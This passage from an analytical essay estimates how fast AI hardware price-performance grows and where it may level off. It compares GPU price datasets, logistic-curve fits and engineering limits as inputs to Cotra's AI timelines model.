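The wording of the question explains much of the remaining disagreement with Cotra. It asked for a chip's retail price at release, while her 2022 estimate allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Her value was 5.4 times the tournament's. A year of progress at her doubling time explains a factor of 1.3, and a discount that divides the price by two to three leaves a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 unexplained. Hadshar also concluded that the discount would explain most of the difference.

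The size of the forecasters' error depends on the utilisation assumed. An H100 cost about $28,000 in 2024. Over three years, that gives 3.3e18 FLOP per dollar at peak speed, or 1.3e18 at 40% utilisation. The median forecast was too low by a factor of nearly five against the first figure and nearly two against the second, though the second falls inside the tournament's interval. We can infer little from this error about the superforecasters' judgement of long-run trends. But Hadshar inferred a halving time of 4.1 years from their answers for 2024 and 2050, so that estimate starts from a value that was too low.

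### How much the starting value moves the curve

With a doubling time of 2.5 years and the ceiling fixed at 1e24 FLOP per dollar, these starting values produce the following midpoints.

| Source of starting value | Date | FLOP per dollar | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | 2025 | 4.0e17 | 2078 |
| Tournament median | End of 2024 | 7.0e17 | 2076 |
| Average chip with server and electricity | End of 2025 | 2.3e18 | 2072 |
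| Average chip, chip price only | End of 2025 | 3.3e18 | 2071 |
| Cotra's 2022 revision | 2025 | 3.8e18 | 2070 |
| TPU v6e at Google's cost | End of 2025 | 8.5e18 | 2068 |

Although the highest starting value is 21 times the lowest, the midpoints all fall within about ten years of each other. But in the decades before the slowdown, affordable compute is proportional to the starting value.

With the ceiling held at 1e24, the revision brings the midpoint forward by eight years. The newer chip and the discount each account for 3.3 years (2.5 × log2(2.5)), and higher utilisation accounts for the other 1.5. If the ceiling rises by a factor of 2.5 to reflect the discount, the revision brings the midpoint forward by less than five years, to 2073.

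## Setting the doubling time from past prices

A forecaster can look up today's chip prices but has to infer the doubling time from how prices fell in the past. Published estimates for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI training, range from 1.5 to 5.1 years, mostly because analysts measure different things. With a ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar and a starting value of 3.3e18 at the end of 2025, the shorter doubling time puts the curve's midpoint in 2053 and the longer one in 2118.

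### Fitting the line

On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling is a straight line. An analyst plots the logarithm of each chip's FLOP/s per dollar against its release date and fits the line that comes closest to the points. With logarithms to base 10, the slope is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, and

doubling time = 0.301 / slope

where 0.301 is log10(2). A slope of 0.12 gives 2.5 years.

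Economists often report the slope itself as a percentage, which can mislead. With natural logarithms, a "decline rate" of 74% a year means prices fall by 52% a year. With base-10 logarithms, a rate of 8% means they fall by 17%. Converting all the rates to doubling times avoids this confusion.

The estimated doubling time depends more on the choice of data than on the arithmetic. A line fitted to every chip on the market tracks the typical product, while using only the best chip of each month tracks the frontier. Launch prices don't reflect later discounts and markups. Counting each model once gives a chip that sold a few thousand units as much weight as one that sold millions.

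Inflation has a smaller effect. If inflation is 2.5% a year, FLOP per dollar that doubles every 2.5 years in ordinary dollars doubles every 2.3 years in constant dollars. No comprehensive price index exists for AI goods, so Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts for consumer prices, which reflect what else the money could have bought. Cotra's model measures spending in constant dollars, so it needs an inflation-adjusted doubling time.

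### The record since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) collects prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the computers of 2006. The price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006, halving every 3.7 years on average. But it barely moved until the mid-1940s and then fell much faster. The table converts the rates for each period.

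| Period | Fall in price per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 |

A forecaster in 1985 who extrapolated from the previous ten years would have expected computation to become about 75 times cheaper by 2005. At the rates in the table, it became about 740,000 times cheaper, so the forecast would have been off by a factor of nearly 10,000. Nordhaus left open why progress was slower in the 1960s and 1970s.

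These figures measure how fast a computer completes standard tasks, not FLOP. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares long records from four sources. Three of them count instructions or similar units and show computing per dollar doubling every 1.5 to 1.7 years since the 1940s. One of the three, by Sandberg and Bostrom, also counts FLOP and gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 2.8. The fourth source is a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts considered dubious. Sandberg and Bostrom's FLOP figure is the closest match to what the logistic curve forecasts, though it comes from an era of general-purpose processors.

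### The slow decade and Cotra's 2.5 years

Until about 2004, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When that stopped, clock speeds stalled. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers. Averaged over four benchmarks, computing per dollar doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005 and every 3.4 years over the next decade. At the pace of 2015 to 2022, a doubling would have taken more than 20 years. That last figure is partly due to a single benchmark on which costs rose, and the pandemic's chip shortages may have made it worse.

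GPUs improved faster, but how much faster depends on the type of arithmetic. For AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), Asya Bergal collected 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs, apparently from online retailers. Bergal discarded the lowest 5% of prices and tracked the cheapest computation among the rest. For 32-bit arithmetic, the price was falling tenfold every 17 years, a doubling time of 5.1 years. The doubling time was 3.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic and about 1.5 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step.

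These speeds differ so much because designers had been devoting more of each chip to the arithmetic that AI uses. Space on a chip is limited, so transistors used for one format are unavailable for another. AI Impacts suggested that the rapid 16-bit gains might be a "catching up" effect that involved little fundamental progress. The estimates also depended on the type of price used. Launch prices for 32-bit computation implied a tenfold fall in 12.5 years instead of 17, and different starting dates explain only part of the gap.

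In her report, Cotra weighed the recent doubling time of three to four years against the one to two years of Moore's law. According to Hadshar's summary, she thought the recent trend was probably more informative and probably reflected diminishing returns. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology, and she thought it would be wrong to extrapolate from one slow decade so far into the future. She also expected a one-off improvement over the next five to ten years as manufacturers specialised their chips for deep learning, and she expected new technologies to contribute later.

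Her doubling time of 2.5 years is halfway between the midpoints of those two ranges. She chose it by judging how much weight each period deserves, not by running a regression. Her list of possible improvements to silicon chips provides a partial check. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that these improvements multiply to a gain of about 144 times in roughly 20 years, which implies a doubling time of 2.8 years.

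The weak point is how long the curve keeps this rate. Cotra described it as the pace "around 2025", when she expected specialisation to be helping. Her curve continues at almost the same pace into the 2060s, well after the one-off gain from specialisation should have ended, so the forecast needs another source of improvement to replace it.

### What 470 GPUs showed

In 2022, Epoch AI combined two earlier collections into a dataset of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI divided each GPU's peak 32-bit speed by its price. A single trend line fitted to all the GPUs gave a doubling time of 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72, almost exactly Cotra's figure.

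Among subsets of the chips, the doubling time was 2.07 years (interval 1.54 to 3.13) for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train AI models, and 2.95 years for the chips with the best price-performance in each month. Epoch AI preferred the figure for all chips, partly because the faster trend in the AI-training GPUs could mean that laboratories had started buying better hardware. It considered a doubling time under two years or over three implausible.

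That confidence depended on fitting a single straight line. When Coyle and Hampton refitted the same 470 GPUs with a line that bends in 2015, the doubling time was 2.1 years before the bend and 3.7 years after it (95% interval about 2.7 to 6.0). The slowdown is statistically significant. An interval around a straight line reflects how tightly the points cluster around it, but doesn't account for the possibility that the line is the wrong shape.

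The 32-bit measure probably overstates the slowdown, because designers were moving transistors to 16-bit arithmetic during these years. The study's 16-bit data can't confirm or rule this out, because they cover only 91 chips and give a doubling time of 2.3 years, with an interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years.

### Growth since 2023

The newest evidence is the spending-weighted series used to set the end-2025 starting value. Epoch AI's fitted line for this series rises 49% a year in constant dollars from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), a doubling time of 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45% a year.

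The next table recalculates the average from the published data for selected quarters. An H100 at its 2025 price scores 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

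Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, growing by about 6% a year, because most spending went to the same H100 line. It then grew at close to a doubling per year as Blackwell chips replaced the older ones. The changeover was mostly complete by the last quarter, when the average rose by only 2.5%.

A series with only one full change of generation is a poor guide to the average pace over several, and the 90% interval doesn't account for this. Even within the series, the estimate depends on the method. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives a 2.5-fold rise in performance per dollar, which is 40% a year, or a doubling time of 2.1 years.

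Export rules also distort the timing. In 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth of the H20, a chip it designed mainly to comply with US limits on exports to China. The H20 offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Excluding it raises measured growth in the flat period (the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2024) from 5% to 12% a year.

A comparison over a longer period supports the faster estimate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, so it is 37 times as cost-effective. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years. But both results partly reflect the GB300's unusual speed in 4-bit arithmetic.

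### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs dominate AI training, and studying them alone avoids mixing in gaming cards. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues examined 102 models from 2007 to 2025 and found launch prices for 68 of them. 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, doubling every 2.0 years, and 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. The prices aren't adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the doubling times a little shorter.

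The 16-bit figure is faster than the 30% a year that Epoch AI found in a broader set of chips. The difference comes partly from the treatment of tensor cores, circuits that Nvidia introduced in 2017 to multiply whole grids of numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues include them in the trend as soon as they appear, while Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, counts them as a separate, additional gain. Including them makes sense for a forecast of training costs, since developers use them, but that doesn't settle whether they should affect the growth rate after 2025.

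Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar rose much more slowly, by about 8% a year, a doubling time of nine years. To keep a chip busy, software therefore has to do about a third more 16-bit arithmetic each year for every byte the chip fetches. A forecast that holds utilisation constant assumes that software can do this. If utilisation instead fell from 40% to 20% over a decade, a two-year doubling time in peak speed would become a 2.5-year doubling time in usable FLOP.

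### Gains that cannot be repeated

Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, so moving from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4 multiplies speed by about eight. A number needs at least one bit, so only two more halvings are possible. Even if training still worked at such low precision, they would multiply speed by at most about four, which is five years of progress at a doubling time of 2.5 years.

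In its 2024 version of "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia claimed a 1,000-fold gain in speed over eight years, a doubling time of 0.8 years. The comparison starts with 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and ends with 20,000 trillion at 4 bits. The later figure also uses sparsity, a mode that doubles the theoretical speed when half of the numbers are zero. Narrower numbers inflate the gain by a factor of four and sparsity by a factor of two. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold and the doubling time is 1.1 years. These figures measure only speed and don't account for higher prices.

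Epoch AI's spending-weighted series mostly avoids the problem because it counts bit-operations, so a chip that runs twice as fast at half the width scores the same. The GB300 is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues list its close relative, the B300, as 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 bits, when twice as fast would be normal. The GB300's 200-fold lead over the P100 suggests that Epoch AI used the 4-bit speed, since the two chips' 16-bit speeds differ by a factor of only about 120.

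Reducing the GB300's score by the same proportion and refitting the line lowers growth from 49% a year to 40%. The doubling time becomes 2.1 years, close to the 16-bit result for Nvidia's chips since 2007.

That longer trend also includes one-off gains. Nvidia's older chips had no 16-bit hardware, so the early part of the series uses their 32-bit speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit support and then tensor cores together raised speed by roughly an order of magnitude. At 41% a year, FLOP per dollar grew by 2.7 orders of magnitude in 18 years. Subtracting the one-off order of magnitude leaves 1.7, which raises the doubling time from 2.0 years to 3.2.

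Subtracting the whole order of magnitude probably removes too much. Computing has had many one-time gains over its history, and a forecaster who removes all of them from the past while allowing for none in the future will predict too little progress. But tensor cores were an easy gain, because earlier GPUs used so little of their area for the arithmetic that AI needs. If new kinds of specialisation supply half an order of magnitude every 18 years, the doubling time is 2.5 years.

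### Shortages and profit margins

The price of a chip depends on competition as well as engineering. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices rose by 15% a year across Nvidia's data-centre range and by 23% for the fastest chip of each year. Some of the increase paid for larger chips and more expensive memory, but Nvidia's market power also lets it keep part of the benefit of each new generation. If a supplier's growing markup made computation twice as expensive after a decade as it would otherwise have been, FLOP per dollar would double three times instead of four, and the measured doubling time would rise from 2.5 years to 3.3.

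The effect could also reverse. At Google's own cost, the TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the average chip sold at the end of 2025. If competition brought everyone's price-performance up to that level, it would add 1.3 doublings without any better technology. This is an upper estimate of the gain from lower margins, because Google's figure leaves out its design costs.

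Shortages can raise GPU prices within months. AI Impacts attributed a rise in GPU prices in 2017 to cryptocurrency miners, who were buying the same cards. Rents for H100s on one-year contracts, as reported by Nishball, Nanos and colleagues, rose 38% between October 2025 and April 2026. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, that increase cancels 14 months of progress for anyone renting the chip. Epoch AI's series doesn't include this increase because it ends in 2025 and tracks purchase prices.

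A price shock like this distorts a doubling time estimated from a short record more than one estimated from a long record. If purchase prices also rose by 38% at the end of the period, a doubling time calculated from the first and last points would lengthen from 1.7 years to 2.3 over a three-year record, but only from 2.5 years to 2.7 over a 15-year record. Once the shortage ended, the estimate from the short record would fall just as sharply. Unless there is reason to expect shortages to keep getting worse, they should affect the near-term price but have little influence on a doubling time meant to last for decades.

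### A range for the forecast

Placed side by side, the GPU estimates disagree less than they first appear to.

| Source | Data | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2011–2020, 32-bit, resellers' prices | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts | 2015–2020, 16-bit, resellers' prices | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021, 32-bit, 470 GPUs | 2.5 |
| Coyle and Hampton | The same GPUs after 2015 | 3.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025, 32-bit, Nvidia | 2.5 |
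| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025, 16-bit, Nvidia | 2.0 |
| Recalculated from the row above | One order of magnitude removed | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025, weighted by spending | 1.7 |
| Recalculated from the row above | GB300's 4-bit advantage removed | 2.1 |

A doubling time of 2 to 3.5 years, with a central value of 2.5, fits this evidence. The 2-year figure assumes that new kinds of specialisation will keep adding as much as tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic did, and that neither slow memory nor rising margins will absorb the gains. The 3.5-year figure assumes that such gains are over and that memory or prices will slow progress somewhat further. The central value assumes that about half of those gains will recur.

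The 1.7-year estimate depends too heavily on one product generation to extend for decades. The 5.1-year estimate is for 32-bit arithmetic during a period when manufacturers were not concentrating on it.

The superforecasters' 4.1 years is harder to dismiss because it is an actual forecast. But Hadshar notes that their question did not cover improvements specific to machine learning, such as lower precision, while Cotra's estimate did. On the long run, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether new technologies such as optical computing would make computation much cheaper. Correcting the tournament's low starting value would widen the disagreement, because the same forecast for 2050, starting from 1.3e18 FLOP per dollar in 2024, implies a doubling time of 4.8 years. Anyone who expects no major new technology could reasonably choose a doubling time longer than 3.5 years.

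The last table applies the range to a starting value of 3.3e18 FLOP per dollar at the end of 2025, with the ceiling at 1e24.

| Doubling time | FLOP per dollar, end of 2035 | FLOP per dollar, end of 2050 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1e20 | 1.9e22 | 2062 |
| 2.5 years | 5.3e19 | 3.4e21 | 2071 |
| 3.5 years | 2.4e19 | 4.7e20 | 2089 |

After ten years, the forecasts using the shortest and longest doubling times differ by a factor of about four. By 2050 they differ by a factor of 40, twice the spread between the highest and lowest starting values.

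## What past prices say about the ceiling

A forecaster can estimate the doubling time from past prices, but can't estimate the ceiling, C, by fitting a logistic curve to them. The curve hardly bends until it is close to its ceiling, and chip prices are far too scattered for a slight bend to show.

### Why an early fit cannot find it

A logistic curve that is six orders of magnitude below its ceiling falls short of steady doubling by only one part in a million. At the end of 2025, with FLOP per dollar at 3.3e18, the shortfall would be about three parts in a million for a ceiling of 1e24 and three parts in ten thousand for a ceiling of 1e22. Both shortfalls are far smaller than the differences between chips in the same year, when Nvidia's GB300 offered about seven times the performance per dollar of its H20.

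Averaging over many chips reduces the noise, but not nearly enough to locate a ceiling. In the second quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's spending-weighted average was 25% below a trend that doubled every 2.5 years from early 2023. By the end of 2025 it was 18% above that trend. Older data are much noisier. Grace (2017) remarked that points accurate only to within three orders of magnitude can still show a rise of ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but that the noise could hide half an order of magnitude of recent progress.

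Solar power has the same problem at a later stage of growth. Planetary Technologies' *How Fast Is The Energy Transition Going?* (2025) compared the world's installed solar capacity with logistic curves that level off at totals from 10 to 100 terawatts, and found that all of them fit the historical data. At the end of 2024, the world could have been anywhere from 1.5% to 15% of the way to the final total. Computing power per dollar is at 0.03% of a 1e22 ceiling and 0.0003% of a 1e24 ceiling.

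### How close a series must come

To calculate when the data could rule out a ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar, suppose the true ceiling is 1e22, the doubling time is 2.5 years and FLOP per dollar is 3.3e18 at the end of 2025. Suppose also that the forecaster has one average for each year since 2006, with a random error of 0.1 orders of magnitude (about 26%), similar to the swings in Epoch AI's series.

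The forecaster estimates the starting value and doubling time from the same data, so changes in those estimates can offset part of the bend in the 1e24 curve. At the end of 2053, the curve is 44% below steady doubling, but a doubling time of 2.55 years and a slightly different starting value reduce that gap to 31%. The strength of the evidence is the square root of the sum of the squared remaining gaps (in orders of magnitude), divided by 0.1.

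| End of year | Share of the 1e22 ceiling | Evidence against 1e24 (standard errors) | Chance of ruling out 1e24 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.03% | 0.0 | 5% |
| 2046 | 10% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 2049 | 20% | 1.1 | 19% |
| 2051 | 31% | 1.8 | 42% |
| 2053 | 44% | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2054 | 51% | 3.5 | 94% |
| 2057 | 70% | 6.3 | over 99% |

The 5% in the first row is the false alarm rate. The chance of telling the two ceilings apart doesn't reach 80% until 2053, about a year before the midpoint, even though they differ by a factor of 100. Cutting the error from 26% to 7% would bring that date forward by only about five years. If the true ceiling were 1e24, telling it apart from 1e26 would take until about 2070. With real data, this would probably take longer, because product cycles push prices off trend for several years at a time and the doubling time may change for other reasons.

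With only 20 annual averages, the series must get even closer to its ceiling, reaching about 70% of it, to have the same 80% chance of showing a visible bend. A record from 2006 to 2025 with no visible bend would therefore rule out only ceilings below roughly one and a half times today's FLOP per dollar.

### Published tests of logistic fits

Simulations also show that the data must cover a large part of the curve to give a good estimate of the ceiling. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data. When the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the same 20% margin with 95% confidence.

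That is good precision, but to use the rule a forecaster must already know that the data cover half the curve, which depends on the ceiling. A looser rule in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) has the same problem. The paper fitted curves to the first 10 days of epidemics that had already levelled off, then to the first 11, and so on, and treated a prediction as unreliable if the fitted ceiling was more than three times the latest count. A fit that puts the ceiling too low can easily pass that test. Even when a series has reached a third of its ceiling, a forecaster in the computing example above has only an even chance of telling 1e22 from 1e24.

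Fitted logistic curves often put the ceiling too low. Modis warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make the bias worse. Modis suggests fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Modis did this for the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later the forecast was still 18% too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, lists the same bias among the three main difficulties with logistic curves.

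Early data reveal the growth rate much better than the ceiling. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), fits to the early and middle parts of a simulated logistic curve gave an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling, but the growth rate and starting value could be estimated together from the same data. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) found a similar pattern in a standard epidemic model, where the final size of an outbreak was often hard to estimate but its initial growth rate was easier.

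In Nordhaus's data, computing power per dollar grew half as fast in the decade before 1985 as it had in 1955–1965. On a logistic curve, that slowdown puts the ceiling at about twice the 1980 level. Progress then sped up again, so a logistic curve fitted in 1985 would have set the ceiling too low.

### Half of past progress

If a curve fit can't find the ceiling, a forecaster can assume that the remaining gain will be a fixed fraction of the past gain. Cotra, for example, assumes half as many orders of magnitude as in the past 60 years. The result depends heavily on which price record the forecaster uses to measure the past gain. The next table applies Cotra's rule to the long records that AI Impacts compared. The ceilings are calculated from a 2020 value of 9.5e17 FLOP per dollar, which is Cotra's revised 2025 value halved twice.

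| Record | Years per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude in 60 years | Half of that | Ceiling (FLOP per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP | 7.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 7.5e21 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, instructions | 5.6 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 2.2e23 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, instructions | 5.2 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 5.4e23 |
| Wikipedia, FLOP | 3.9 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 5.7e25 |

The highest ceiling is about 7,600 times the lowest. Without the Wikipedia data, which include only two entries from before 1990, the highest is still 70 times the lowest. Cotra's six orders of magnitude are close to the results from the two records that count instructions, but the better of the two FLOP records, which measures something closer to what she was forecasting, supports only four orders of magnitude.

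The rule also has a poor track record. Nordhaus's rates make it possible to apply it at earlier dates:

- In 1965, computing per dollar had gained 3.9 orders of magnitude in 60 years, nearly all of them since 1945. Half of that is just under two, and computing passed that ceiling around 1980.
- In 1985, the gain over 60 years was 6.3 orders of magnitude. Half is 3.2, which computing passed in 1995.

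Both ceilings were meant to hold for most of a century and lasted 15 years or less. These failures show that the rule is no special help in predicting a change of technology. They don't prove that it will fail again, since both come from a period of rapid growth, and any ceiling rule seems wrong until growth stops.

There is also no obvious reason to choose half. Suppose a forecaster knows only the size of the past gain, and treats today as equally likely to fall anywhere along the total climb, measured in orders of magnitude. The median remaining gain then equals the past gain, and a ceiling that allows only half the past gain would be too low two times in three. Choosing half therefore requires another reason for pessimism, such as the recent slowdown or knowledge of physical limits. Cotra's ceiling is easier to defend because it applies only up to 2100, but using half as a general rule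 is a judgement.

### Trends that did flatten

Several trends behind computing per dollar have slowed. CPU clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines*, computing per watt doubled every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but by 2015 a doubling took 2.5 years. The price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell tenfold every five years on average from 1957 to 2020, but much more slowly after 2010.

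Computing per dollar kept rising after clock speeds stopped rising because engineers found other ways to improve it. They put several processor cores on each chip, and AI researchers moved their work to GPUs, which perform many calculations in parallel. Designers then added circuits for the arithmetic that AI uses most. *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes how they also saved power by using numbers with fewer bits. A forecaster in 2007 who treated the clock-speed limit as a ceiling on computing per dollar would have missed a gain of about 500-fold (2.7 orders of magnitude) by 2025 in the 16-bit speed per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

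Switching to GPUs helped only some programs. Those that can't use parallel hardware still run on CPUs, whose computing per dollar has grown slowly since 2015. Memory still has no equivalent of the GPU. AI training could switch to faster-improving chips because it consists largely of calculations that can run in parallel, and because the market was large enough to pay for new designs.

### Were the escapes repeatable?

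On one reading of this history, it is too early to set a ceiling, because computing has outgrown the limits of each earlier technology. Modis's account of when logistic curves apply supports this reading. A logistic curve applies to a well-defined "species" competing for a limited resource, and computing per dollar has changed technology too often to count as one species. Modis also argues that a forecast should treat any kind of event that occurred often in the historical data as normal. By that standard, new computing technologies are part of the trend, and a forecaster needs a reason to expect them to stop appearing.

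Some people even expect growth to accelerate. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* contrasts a roughly tenfold gain by 2030 from ordinary exponential growth with a gain closer to 1,000-fold if the long-run acceleration continues. A 1,000-fold gain over the paper's seven-year period would require a doubling every 0.7 years. Epoch AI's average rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, a pace that would give a tenfold gain in seven years.

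The opposite reading is that each escape used up a route for good. The move from CPUs to GPUs happened once, and shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4 leaves only two more halvings. Hadshar reports that one team of forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued that if early progress came from the easiest improvements, later progress must be harder. Money may also run short. A reader from the chip industry, commenting on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, pointed out that the newest machines for printing chip patterns cost 2.5 times as much as the previous type, and that their maker sells only a few hundred machines a year. If total spending stayed flat and every generation raised the price by the same factor, sales would fall to one machine a year after about six generations.

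Cotra's list of foreseeable improvements fits this second reading quite well. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks the 144-fold gain into a factor of three from better transistors, six from designing chips for deep learning, and eight from lower costs as designs stabilise and manufacturers spread their research spending over longer production runs. The last factor becomes available because progress slows, and it can't be repeated. Reaching a ceiling one million times the 2020 level would take a further factor of about 7,000 from sources that aren't on the list. Cotra is therefore already assuming that engineers will find substantial new improvements, and someone who thinks these are running out should set the ceiling lower.

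Progress has continued through new routes after earlier slowdowns, which is a good reason not to treat a slowdown in one component as the end of progress. This history is weaker evidence about how many routes remain, because there have been only a handful of major changes and they differed greatly in size. There is a convincing case that particular routes, such as using shorter numbers, will run out, but we can't use it to count routes that nobody has discovered.

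Long before a curve fit can find the ceiling, price data should show whether new sources of improvement are appearing about as fast as old ones run out. If the 16-bit speed per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre chips keeps doubling every 2.0 years without further help from shorter numbers or lower profit margins, they are. A doubling time that drifts towards 3.2 years, the past pace without one-off gains, would suggest that they are not. Seven annual averages would give at least an 80% chance of telling these doubling times apart, assuming the same 26% error as before. The answer could therefore be fairly clear by the early 2030s, or a few years later if product cycles distort the data.

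Other evidence would help identify the cause of a slowdown. A commercial optical processor that trained large models more cheaply than GPUs would be strong evidence that computing can escape its current limits, as would a return to rapid falls in memory prices. Rising development costs for each generation, together with smaller gains per dollar, would be evidence of depletion. But a forecaster couldn't work out how high the ceiling is from a slowdown or its cause, and would still need to estimate how much each remaining route could yield.

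## Estimating the ceiling from engineering and physics

Forecasters can't determine the ceiling from past prices, so they have to estimate how much faster engineers can make a chip, how cheaply a factory can produce it and how little electricity each operation can use. Published estimates of the ceiling range from about 1e19 to 2e27 FLOP per dollar. They differ so widely mainly because some cover only better versions of today's chips, while others include technologies that nobody has built yet.

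### Improvements that engineers can already describe

Cotra started with a list of foreseeable improvements to silicon chips over about 20 years. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the factors, which multiply to 144.

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Manufacturers spread research costs over more chips | 2 |
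| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer working life | 2 |
| Economies of scale, with more specialised and better optimised production | 2 |

The last three make chips cheaper rather than better, and they depend on progress slowing down. A company that replaces its design every two years must recover the research cost from two years of sales. If the design stays on the market for four years, each chip's share of that cost falls by about half. Buyers can also keep a chip longer when nothing much better is about to replace it.

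The factor of six combines two changes, which Hadshar quotes from Cotra's report. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gives a factor of two. Reducing the cost of communication, the movement of numbers between memory and the arithmetic circuits, gives a factor of three. Cotra estimated that communication made up 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU and expected chips with memory closer to the arithmetic circuits to reduce it to roughly the cost of the arithmetic.

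That change alone would not quite cut the total cost by a factor of three. If communication is 75% of the cost and falls until it equals arithmetic, at 25%, the total only halves. For the total to fall threefold, communication would have to shrink to about 8% of the original cost, a ninefold cut. With a factor of two instead of three, multiplying all the factors in the list gives 96 instead of 144.

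The result in FLOP per dollar depends on the 2020 value. Cotra's original value of 1e17 gives 1.4e19, while the 9.5e17 implied by her 2022 revision gives 1.4e20. The higher figure is the better guide, because the average chip sold at the end of 2025 already delivered 3.3e18, about a quarter of the lower figure. If FLOP per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, it will reach 1.4e20 in 2039. The improvements Cotra foresees would then be used up at almost the same time as she stops being confident in the forecast.

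### From 144-fold to a million-fold

A ceiling one million times the 2020 level is about 7,000 times higher than the list's maximum result. The ceiling of 1e24 in Cotra's model is 69,000 times the list's result when both start from 1e17.

Cotra relies on judgement to fill this gap. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she sees a substantial possibility of improvements to silicon chips that nobody has thought of yet, and of a switch to a more exotic kind of hardware. Of the candidates she lists, optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current, seemed the closest because companies were already working on it.

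One new technology might not be enough for a millionfold gain. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin estimates that replacing transistors with another kind of switch could increase speed by five to 1,000 times, but adds that it might not happen at all. Multiplying the top of that range by all the gains on Cotra's list gives 144,000, about a seventh of a million. The new switches would also have to cost no more than transistors.

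Experimental optical switches change state a thousand to a million times faster than transistors, but Constantin points out that designers can't pack them densely. A channel that carries light can't be much narrower than the wavelength of the light used, which is hundreds of nanometres, whereas transistors have features of tens of nanometres. According to *The physics of optical computing* (2023), researchers have mostly moved away from copying digital logic with light and are trying other designs. These designs need memory, but nobody has a dense optical memory that could be mass-produced. *AI-on-Chip Systems* explains that an optical processor therefore has to fetch its data from electronic memory and convert it every time, which shifts the memory bottleneck without removing it.

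A large gain from some new technology by 2100 is still quite possible. But this evidence gives no reason to expect a 7,000-fold gain rather than a 70-fold or 700,000-fold one, and most of the distance to Cotra's ceiling, in orders of magnitude, depends on that number.

### How fast a GPU can get by shrinking transistors

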